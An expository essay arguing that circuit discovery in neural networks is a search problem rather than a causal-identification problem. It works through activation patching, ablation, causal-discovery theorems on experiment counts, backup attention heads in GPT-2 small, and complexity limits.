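# Why free interventions turn circuit discovery into search rather than identification

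## A neural network as a causal graph that is already known

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The trained network often performs its task well while its makers have little idea how. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks work. Much of it is circuit discovery, the attempt to locate a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour.

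Circuit discovery borrows many of its ideas from causal discovery, a branch of statistics. In causal discovery, a researcher has measurements of a set of variables, such as the activity of a few hundred genes, and wants to know which of them influence which. The answer is a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The researcher can't observe the arrows directly and has to infer them from the data and whatever experiments are feasible.

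A neural network's code specifies its causal graph. Anyone with the code and the weights can look up which quantities feed into which, change one of them, and see what happens to the rest. One could therefore argue that circuit discovery involves no causal inference of the usual kind, and that its real difficulties are searching an enormous number of candidate parts, deciding what to search for, and making the result readable. To judge this argument, we need a few definitions and a network small enough to check by hand.

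### The computation graph and interventions on it

A computation graph shows a network as nodes, which hold values, and edges, which run from each value to the values that depend on it directly. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden nodes and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

ReLU, a standard neural network function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On the input (3, 1), the hidden values are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. On (1, 4), they are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. The network computes |x1 − x2|, the distance between its inputs, using h1 when x1 is larger and h2 when x2 is larger. Its graph has six edges, two into each of h1, h2 and y.

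In a language model, the nodes may be single neurons (individual numbers such as h1), whole layers, or attention heads, the units that move information from one position in a text to another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the graph's level of detail as the researcher's choice. Even when that level is fixed, the edges are partly a matter of convention. The transformer, the usual architecture for language models, adds each layer's output to a running total that later layers read, so many researchers draw an edge from every component to every later one. Researchers also dispute whether heads or neurons are the right units at all.

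An intervention replaces one or more internal values with chosen ones during a run and lets everything downstream recompute. Setting h1 to 0 is usually written do(h1 = 0). Activation patching is an intervention that takes the chosen values from a run on another input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this an interchange intervention. For example, patching h1 from (1, 4) into (3, 1) means running the network on (1, 4), which gives h1 = 0, then running it on (3, 1) with h1 overwritten by that 0. The output on (3, 1) falls from 2 to 0.

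That change in output is the field's basic measurement, but its name varies. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls it the total effect of altering h1. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the same difference, with the sign reversed, an indirect effect, because it treats h1 as a mediator through which the input influences the output.

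Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting the component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. On (3, 1), setting h1 to zero gives an output of 0, and setting it to 1, its average over the two inputs above, gives an output of 1. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from other inputs, and cite an argument that zeros and averages push a network too far from the activations it could really have. Patching does not seem to avoid this problem entirely. In the small network, patching h2 instead of h1 from (1, 4) into (3, 1) gives an output of 5, with h1 at 2 and h2 at 3. Each value can occur separately, but no input can produce both together.

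### Circuits and how to score them

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that is proposed to produce a given behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, add the minimal requirement that it contain a path from an input to an output. To test a circuit, a researcher keeps its edges intact, ablates everything else, and compares the output with that of the full network. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the two match. Méloux and colleagues measure it by the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Faithfulness has an unrelated meaning in causal discovery, where the causal faithfulness assumption holds that every independence in the data reflects the graph and none comes from effects cancelling out.

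One circuit keeps the three edges that run through h1 (x1 to h1, x2 to h1, h1 to y) and puts zero on every other edge. On (3, 1) it gives 2, which is right, but on (1, 4) it gives 0 where the full network gives 3. The circuit is locally correct, meaning that it matches the network on a given finite set of inputs, as long as every input in that set has x1 at least as large as x2. It is not globally correct, because it does not match the network on all possible inputs.

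So a circuit has a score only relative to an objective, which is the full rule for scoring candidates and includes a behaviour metric, the ablation values, the inputs and a penalty on size. Conmy and colleagues describe an example from earlier work on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model favours two-digit endings above 17. The earlier researchers measured this behaviour as the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the others, and took the ablation values from altered sentences that favour no particular ending. Choosing a different metric or different ablation values would have set a different problem.

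Papers also differ on whether a circuit must be as small as possible. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) requires the smallest subgraph whose loss on the task, a measure of its errors, exceeds the full network's by no more than a set tolerance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that the subgraph be the smallest, on the grounds that finding the smallest one is intractable.

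### A structural causal model with no hidden noise

Statisticians' standard tool for describing a system of causes is the structural causal model. McGrath and colleagues define it as having four parts: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; for each endogenous variable, a function that computes it from other variables; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant.

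The small network fits without any adjustment. The exogenous variables are x1 and x2. The endogenous variables are h1, h2 and y, and the three equations above are their functions. The probability distribution is whatever distribution of inputs the researcher uses. The same translation works for a transformer with billions of weights, where the prompt is the exogenous variable and all activations and outputs are endogenous.

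Structural causal models in other sciences normally include noise terms, which this one lacks. *Trust Your ∇* (2022), a paper on choosing experiments for causal discovery, gives the usual form, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. In a study of blood pressure, the noise would stand for everything about the patient that nobody measured. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but cannot do both to the same patient at the same moment, and by the next visit the noise has changed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small feedforward network as a structural causal model and observes that it has no extra randomness inside, so the input and the intervention together determine every value. (For networks that do use random numbers, McGrath and colleagues add the source of noise as another exogenous variable.)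 One can run the toy network on (3, 1) twice, with h1 at 2 and then at 0, and only h1 can account for the difference in y.

Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causal inference, separates questions about association (does A go along with B?) from questions about intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual questions (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Counterfactual questions are the hardest because only one version of the case ever happens. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place activation patching at the level of intervention. They hold that a claim of necessity, such as that the output would have been different without some component, is counterfactual and requires a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. For a component of the network, the network itself is that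 model, so running it again on (3, 1) with h1 set to zero shows whether the output would have been different without h1. Their warning has more force for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody has an equation for it.

### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Causal discovery is hard because many graphs fit the same data.
2. A trained network's code and weights supply its graph and every function in it.
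3. A researcher can set any node to any value, on the same input as before, and repeat the run exactly.
4. A researcher can therefore compute the effect of any fully specified intervention.
5. What remains is to search the possible subgraphs, to choose the objective for the search, and to compress the result into something a person can read.

No single paper seems to make this whole argument, which combines claims that different researchers have made for different purposes. It is well known in causal discovery that many graphs can fit the same data. *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) repeats the standard formulation, that observation alone can identify a graph only up to a Markov equivalence class, a family of graphs that imply the same independences. McGrath and colleagues claim that a network's causal graph is already known, under the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph",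 and Mueller and colleagues also treat the computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim about access most clearly. It contrasts deep learning models with weather, brains and economies, because people can measure and manipulate a model's small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states formally that an intervention and an input together determine a unique value for every variable in the model. In its worked example, changing one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34 moves the output from −1.2 to 0.48, which flips the prediction from false to true.

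Different authors stress search, the choice of objective and compression, the tasks that remain. Conmy and colleagues write that once the graph is specified "one can search for the edges that form the circuit". The toy network has six edges and so 2⁶ = 64 edge subsets, few enough to try them all, but GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail they use. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) connect access and search more closely than anyone else in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They collect statements from neuroscientists and others that networks should be easy to study because they are fully observable and perturbable, but prove that finding small circuits is still infeasible. On the choice of objective, Asiaee notes that a test which swaps each internal coordinate with probability 0.1 supports a different claim from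 one which swaps with probability 0.5. Geiger and colleagues explain the need for compression. They grant that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" but add that these facts do not help people understand the model.

McGrath and colleagues come closest to making the full argument. In a short passage on the difficulties of their work, they say that they know the causal model "with complete certainty", can perform long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. The difficulties they list are that the model has an enormous number of parameters and that these have no obvious meaning. They do not conclude that the only remaining problems are search, the choice of an objective, and compression, and their list omits the choice of an objective.

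*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a dependency graph from recorded activations, much as a causal-discovery method would, but its problem is still one of search because the network's causal graph is already known. Existing circuit methods have to measure the importance of every component and edge separately, which takes too much computation in a large model. The paper therefore fits a sparse linear approximation and accepts a rough skeleton of which components influence which.

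The step from computable effects to the list of remaining tasks is the weakest part of the argument. "Fully specified" refers to one intervention on one input, with a stated output to read. Claims about circuits are usually averages over many inputs, and nobody can run a language model on every sentence. Asiaee therefore treats the average as an unknown quantity to estimate from a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound implies that 738 independent runs put the estimate within 0.05 of the true average with 95 per cent confidence. This is a mild form of statistical inference, because anyone can shrink the error by running the network more often. The estimate gives much weaker support to global claims, since a good average can hide rare inputs on which the circuit fails.

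### Two meanings of identification

A more serious objection is that a circuit can remain ambiguous even after the results of every run are known. Whether this counts against the argument depends on which of two meanings "identification" has. Structure identification means showing that the available evidence fits only one causal graph. This is the goal of causal discovery, and the argument is that a network leaves no need for it. Explanation identifiability means that only one explanation meets the stated criteria once every fact about the network is available. Méloux and colleagues introduced this idea by analogy with statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters.

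The two come apart even in the toy network. Its structure is never in doubt. Now count how many of the 64 edge subsets reproduce the full network's output:

| Inputs to match | Value on a removed edge | Subsets that match | Edges in the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | zero | 7 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | its value on (1, 4) | 2 | 5 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 4) | zero | 1 | 6 |

When the removed edges carry zeros, all seven matching subsets contain the three edges through h1 and differ only in which idle edges around h2 they keep. Requiring the fewest edges leaves only the three-edge circuit. When the removed edges instead carry values from the input (1, 4), that circuit outputs 5, because the missing edge from h2 now carries a 3. The smallest matching circuit then keeps every edge except the one from x1 to h2. The two smallest circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0.6, since they share three of the five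 edges that appear in either. If the circuit must also be correct on (1, 4), only the full graph works.

Every entry in that table is calculated from a network with no unknowns, so the ambiguity comes from the objective. A stricter objective can remove it, at least here. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple perfect circuits within individual small trained networks.

Critics who say that interpretability does have an identification problem are mostly talking about explanations. Joshi and colleagues point out that when patching a set of components changes a behaviour, other pathways may be equally able to produce it, so the experiment does not identify a unique mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that "Validation is not identification", because a high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is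 consistent with the network but leaves open whether it is the cause of the behaviour. None of the ten papers they chose to audit has a section on identification assumptions, and five use a validation score in place of such assumptions without any caveat.

For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that researchers should declare: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric captures the property of interest. None of these concerns an edge missing from the computation graph. Researchers can test the first two with more interventions on the same network, though this may take a lot of computation. More interventions cannot settle the third on their own, because it depends on which property the researcher had in mind.

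## What theorems on causal discovery say interventions can settle

Researchers in causal discovery have worked out how many experiments it takes to find an unknown graph, and when no number of experiments is enough. Their theorems rest on explicit assumptions, so one can check whether each holds for a neural network. The basic difficulty appears with as few as three variables.

### Why observation is not enough

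Suppose a biologist measures the activity of three genes, X, Y and Z, in many cells and finds that all three rise and fall together. Among cells with the same level of Y, however, X and Z are unrelated. Three graphs would produce this pattern. In the chain X → Y → Z, X influences Z only through Y. In the reverse chain, X ← Y ← Z, Z influences X only through Y. In the fork, X ← Y → Z, Y influences both X and Z. In all three graphs, X and Z are associated only through Y, so the association disappears among cells with the same level of Y.

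In the collider, X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are unrelated in the full sample but related among cells with the same Y. For example, if either X or Z can switch Y on, and Y is on in a cell where X is off, then Z must be on in that cell.

The two chains and the fork imply the same independences, so they form one Markov equivalence class, while the collider is alone in its class. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts all 25 loop-free graphs on three variables into 11 classes. Only four graphs are alone in their class (the three possible colliders and the graph with no edges), so even unlimited observation can identify only those four. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every pair of variables shares an edge. These graphs imply no independences, so observation reveals nothing about the direction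 of any edge. The number of loop-free graphs also grows quickly, reaching 29,281 for five variables (Eberhardt, 2012, *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*).

Even this much depends on three assumptions. The causal Markov assumption holds that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry further information about it. The causal faithfulness assumption is the converse, that no independence arises because effects happen to cancel. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two or more measured ones. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) gives the example of a drug whose takers recover more often than other patients. The drug may work, or some unrecorded factor may make people more likely both to take it and to recover.

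An experiment can separate the two chains and the fork. The biologist sets Y at random in each cell, which cuts every arrow into Y and leaves the arrows out of it intact. If the truth is X → Y → Z, only Z responds to Y. If it is X ← Y ← Z, only X responds, and if it is the fork, both do. But when X does not respond to Y, either X causes Y or the two share no edge, and randomising Y has removed the evidence that would tell these apart.

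### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt and colleagues prove that N − 1 experiments, each randomising at most one variable, are enough to find any graph of N variables when N is greater than two. A more traditional method varies one variable while holding all the others constant, and repeats this for every combination of values. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, the traditional method could take at least 295,245 experiments, while the new procedure takes nine.

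N − 1 experiments are enough if each randomises a different variable. Each experiment shows which of the untouched variables share an edge, because two variables that share an edge stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. It also shows which variables respond to the randomised one. If A and B share an edge and B responds when the experimenter randomises A, the edge runs from A to B, since an edge the other way would close a loop. If they share an edge but B does not respond, the edge runs from B to A. The remaining variable needs no experiment, because each of its edges connects it to a variable that the experimenter has already randomised.

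Fewer experiments may not be enough. Suppose an opponent chooses the graph while the experiments are under way. Each time the experimenter randomises a variable, the opponent makes it an effect of every variable not yet randomised. The experiment then cuts the edges into that variable and gives no information about the directions of edges among the rest. After N − 2 experiments, two variables remain, and the edge between them could point either way. The opponent can do this against any sequence of experiments, so choosing each one based on earlier results does not improve the worst case.

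Randomising many variables at once is much faster than randomising them one at a time, even though it cuts every edge among them. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper first published in 2005, classify experiments by how many of a given pair of variables they randomise. An experiment that randomises exactly one is a directional test, and shows whether that variable directly causes the other. An experiment that randomises neither is an adjacency test, and shows whether the two share an edge but not, in the worst case, which way it points. An experiment that randomises both is a zero-information test. Settling a pair takes either a directional test and an adjacency test, or two directional tests that each randomise a different variable.

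To split as many pairs as possible each time, the experimenter therefore randomises half the variables. The next experiment randomises half of each half, the one after that half of each quarter, and so on. After log2(N) experiments, every pair has had a directional test. One more observation-only experiment gives every pair an adjacency test, for a total of log2(N) + 1.

One can run the same scheme by numbering the variables in binary and letting the kth experiment randomise every variable whose kth digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so every pair gets a directional test. With eight variables, numbered 000 to 111, all three experiments randomise variable 111. Its pairing with 110 therefore gets one directional test and two zero-information tests, so a fourth experiment is necessary. With seven variables, the number 111 can go unused, and three experiments are enough. For N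 variables, the exact bound is log2(N), rounded down, plus 1.

No design can beat this bound in the worst case, a graph where every pair of variables shares an edge. An experiment that divides a group of variables leaves at least half of them on the same side, and it doesn't test the direction of the edges among those. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) still cites the bound as the worst-case result. Typical graphs can require far fewer interventions. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) cites a proof that, for one standard family of random graphs, the expected number needed is a constant.

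### Counting experiments for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) counts 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components. If someone had lost the program and could only randomise some components and watch the others, the bound would be 155 experiments if they randomised one component at a time, and 8 if they randomised many at once. The first of the eight would randomise 78 components, giving 6,084 of the 12,090 pairs of components a directional test, 3,003 an adjacency test and 3,003 a zero-information test.

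The network's graph is close to the theorem's worst case. If we follow the common practice of drawing an edge from every component to every later one, the only pairs without an edge are the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer. Knowing in advance which pairs share an edge would help a little. Eberhardt conjectures that the number of experiments would then depend only on the size of the largest set of variables that all share edges with one another. In GPT-2 small that set has 24 members, one head and the MLP from each layer, so the conjecture gives five experiments.

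These counts are only illustrations, though, because a network breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. The list of 156 variables omits a common cause, the prompt, which influences every component. Adding the prompt as a 157th variable fixes this and leaves the bound at 8.

Networks also break the faithfulness assumption, because they are deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Knowing X is enough to know Y, so Y and Z are independent given X even though Y causes Z. The paper notes that the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers graphs from independences, is unreliable on such data. In the network that computes |x1 − x2|, the two inputs determine every other value, so h1 appears unrelated to y given the inputs. The lack of noise makes experiments on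 a network exact, but it also makes passive recordings of its activations unreliable for inferring its graph.

A slower method does not need faithfulness. The philosopher James Woodward defines x as a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on x changes z while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. By that definition, 156 experiments are enough to find the whole graph. Each experiment sets all the components but one and observes the one left out.

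But nobody has to run these experiments, because the code already specifies the graph. An appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) defines every component of GPT-2 small and writes out the forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into an output, as an explicit algorithm. If the eight experiments worked, they could establish only the order of the layers.

This supports the claim that circuit discovery has no problem of structure identification, but knowing the graph reveals little about a network's behaviour. A graph in which nearly every component feeds into every later one is equally compatible with almost any behaviour. Trained networks of the same design share this graph and differ only in their weights.

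### When no experiment on the observed variables is enough

Hidden common causes make the classical problem much harder. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) proves that without causal sufficiency, an experimenter may need N experiments for N variables, including at least one that sets all the variables but one. For 156 components, that means 156 experiments instead of 8. According to *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020), the number of interventions grows in proportion to the number of variables whenever the experimenter cannot rule out hidden causes, even if the system has none.

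Extra assumptions can take the place of experiments. Suppose x affects y with strength a, y affects z with strength b, and all effects are linear. If the total effect of x on z differs from a × b, the difference must come from a direct edge between x and z. Eberhardt reports that when effects are linear, randomising single variables is always enough to recover the graph, even with hidden causes. He also shows that without such an assumption, some cases can't be resolved by any experiment on the observed variables.

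His example has three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v, all of which are either 0 or 1. In the chain model, x influences y and y influences z. The hidden variable u influences x and z, and v influences y and z. The triangle model is the same except for one extra edge, from x straight to z. Both u and v are fair coin flips. When y is 0 the two models behave identically. When y is 1, z comes out as 1 with these probabilities:

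| u | v | Chain, any x | Triangle, x = 0 | Triangle, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the triangle model, x affects z. But an experimenter who cannot see u and v observes only averages, and the last column averages 0.8, so the two models give the same results when the experimenter sets both x and y. Randomising x alone or y alone does not distinguish them either. The deviations cancel between v = 1 and v = 0 separately for each value of u, so they still cancel if x carries information about u. They would stop cancelling if y carried information about v, but when x is 1, the probability that y is 1 does not depend on v. Experiments that set z remove the disputed edge, so they cannot distinguish the models. So every distribution that the experimenter can produce by observing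 or setting x, y and z is the same in both models.

The chain and the triangle make different predictions only when the experimenter also sets the hidden variables. With u and v at 0 and y at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 leaves z's probability at 0.8 in the chain and raises it to 0.9 in the triangle. On Woodward's definition, x in the triangle is a direct cause of z relative to all five variables but not relative to the three observed ones. Eberhardt argues against the view that randomised trials are a gold standard that needs no further assumptions about the system.

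How much this matters outside philosophy is unclear. The cancellation requires the probabilities to satisfy exact equations, and almost any small change to them would break it. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, accepts this but replies that real samples are finite, so an approximate cancellation would be just as hard to detect. The result also covers only interventions that override a variable's normal causes. He finds that a gentler intervention, which only shifts how y responds to its causes, can distinguish a similar pair of models. In his example, one outcome then has a probability of 0.24856 in the triangle and 0.24928 in the chain, a difference that would take an enormous sample to detect.

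Ansanelli and colleagues characterise the pairs of graphs that no experiment on the observed variables can tell apart, whatever the probabilities. The chain and the triangle are not such a pair. Eberhardt gives other probabilities for the triangle under which setting x and y together reveals the extra edge, so the ambiguity comes from the particular probabilities rather than the shapes of the graphs.

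### The same example inside a network

An appendix to *Direct Cause* gives a version of the example in which only u and v are random, so it is easy to build as a small network. In both models, x is the opposite of u, and y is 1 if x or v is 1. In the chain, z is 0 exactly when u, v and y are all 1. In the triangle, z is 0 exactly when u and y are 1 and x differs from v. As before, no experiment that randomises only x, y and z can distinguish the models.

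In a network, u and v are two more numbers in memory, so a researcher can set them. With u, v and y all set to 1, the researcher runs the network twice, first with x at 0 and then with x at 1. In the chain z is 0 both times, while in the triangle it changes from 0 to 1, so two runs are enough to tell which structure the network has.

The researcher could even tell the triangle from the chain without intervening on u or v, by repeating any input on which u is 1. With y held at 1, flipping x always flips z in the triangle and never does in the chain.

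Researchers can also lose the advantage of repeatable inputs by averaging over them. In the triangle, changing x from 0 to 1 raises z on some inputs and lowers it on equally many others, so the average effect is exactly zero. Someone who patches x across many prompts and reports only the mean change in z would conclude that x does not matter, even though the individual runs show that it does. This would recreate the classical problem in a system that does not have it.

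### The classical obstacles, one by one

Someone who holds a network's weights faces fewer obstacles than a biologist or an economist.

- Equivalent graphs are no longer a problem. The program computes its values in a fixed order, so every edge has a known direction. Reading the graph from code also avoids the computational side of causal discovery, where finding the graph that best fits a set of data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

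- Hidden common causes vanish as long as the graph includes every value that the program computes. A researcher who draws a graph of attention heads alone turns the MLPs into hidden causes, but can put them back at any time. This remedy covers the parts of the network but not human concepts, which a researcher may have no unambiguous way to set.

- Cancelling effects can no longer hide an edge, but they can still hide its importance. They may well be common, since Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, point out that engineered and evolved systems often contain pathways that compensate for one another. Suppose b = 2a and c = 3b − 6a. Changing a alone leaves c at 0, but holding b at 0 and raising a from 0 to 1 moves c to −6. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that experiments which set several variables together can recover a graph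 despite such cancellation. They still need an assumption, but a much milder one than faithfulness: setting a variable must visibly change any direct effect that it reaches by only one path. In a network it is easy to set a and b together, but a search that ablates one component at a time would still score a as irrelevant. Language models do compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed one attention layer, a later layer often made up part of the loss.

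- Sampling noise disappears from the single measurement. The theorems assume unlimited data, which no laboratory has, whereas a network's runs repeat exactly, apart from rounding. Only averages over inputs still carry sampling error.

- Ethical limits mostly disappear, and cost shrinks without vanishing. Ansanelli and colleagues note that an experimenter can ask smokers to stop but cannot ethically ask anyone to start, so only one value of that variable is available. A researcher can set a component of a network to any value at all, and nobody falls ill. Each test takes one forward pass, in the procedure that Conmy and colleagues describe, which for GPT-2 small is a fraction of a second of computing. But its 156 components have about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets, and at any price per run that is too many to ablate one after another.

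## Proofs about how hard it is to find a circuit

Ablating the components of GPT-2 small one at a time takes only 156 tests per prompt, but it can miss components that back each other up. Suppose two components, A and B, both feed a third, C, which acts as an OR gate and outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. When A and B are both 1, removing either one alone changes nothing because the other keeps C at 1, so C switches off only if both are removed.

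Conmy and colleagues point out that a single ReLU can make an OR gate. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 0 when both are 0, and 1 otherwise. They built such a gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, and none of the three search methods they tried found both of the gate's inputs.

### Damaging a clean run and repairing a damaged one

Some of these misses disappear if the researcher also patches in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two procedures. Noising copies values from a corrupted run into a clean one, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising copies values from a clean run into a corrupted one, to see what restores it. Let A and B both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching A alone then has these effects on C, and patching B alone has the same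 ones:

| Gate | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising finds the inputs of an AND gate and misses those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by combining the two words. Corrupting either word breaks the completion, but if both are corrupted, restoring only one does not fix it.

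In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this asymmetry to sort edges. They search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to what they call ADDER gates, where each input contributes its own share. To check the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed either one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the output changed. Removing one AND edge changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence because noising had already missed those edges, so a small effect was almost certain.

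If the labels are right, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one arbitrarily chosen edge from each OR gate.

Noising and denoising inputs one at a time can miss dependencies even when both are used. Suppose C is 1 when A1 and A2 are both 1, or when B1 and B2 are both 1. Noising any one of the four inputs leaves the other pair intact, so C stays at 1. Denoising any one of them completes neither pair, so C stays at 0. All eight tests come out negative, although C depends on all four inputs. A researcher would have to patch two inputs at once to detect this. If there were three groups of three inputs, even patching two at once would not change C.

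### Backup components in language models

Trained models do contain backups. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads known as name movers help write that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This preference is originally 2.57, and ablating all three name movers changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

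In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found such compensation between attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. For each layer, they compared its output's direct contribution to the final score with the drop in the score when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of that output. The compensation surprised them partly because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages backups to develop.

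*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across model sizes and families, at the level of single attention heads. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable change. In McGrath and colleagues' model, backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, and Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the remaining 30 per cent is usually enough to reveal the component that normally performs the task.

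Backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. In their construction, the two have the same activations, the same gradients and the same (zero) effect when ablated alone, so no score calculated one component at a time from the intact model can tell them apart. But only the backup becomes important once the primary components are removed.

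Gong and colleagues' remedy is to ablate the three name movers first, then rank the other 141 heads by how much this increases the effect of ablating each one. A known backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model. The method needs only two evaluations per head, plus two that all heads share, but it depends on starting from the right heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other trios whose removal disturbed the model about as much, the figure fell to 40 per cent, worse than guessing. Earlier researchers had already identified the right trio, out of 487,344 possible trios of heads in GPT-2 small.

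*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these cases to an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock gets there first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and backup heads are an example. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the breakage is overdetermined. Under a common test, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first, so neither of the simultaneous rocks counts as a cause of the breakage.

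Under preemption, researchers can start by ablating the components they have already found, which may expose the backups. Overdetermination gives them no such starting point, so Mueller argues that they may need to search over sets of components, and that only testing every combination would guarantee finding the full mechanism. It is unclear how often this matters. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that contributions in a network usually add up, so each one can be detected.

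Mueller also warns against building a circuit by chaining single tests. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. A search that keeps only components that affect the final output can therefore leave out the causes of the components it keeps.

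Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Their circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it included none of that feature's inputs, so it didn't show how the model computed the feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, detectors for particular numbers fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

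### Why a huge number of candidates is not a proof

The number of possible joint tests grows quickly with the number of components tested together. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of components, 620,620 triples and about 23.7 million sets of four. Trying all 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets at a billion tests a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

A problem can have a vast number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives the example of the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. With 156 towns and a possible road between every two, there are more than 10³³⁷ ways to connect them without a loop. Yet we can find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that does not close a loop. Circuit discovery might have had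 a similar shortcut, and showing that it probably has none requires a proof.

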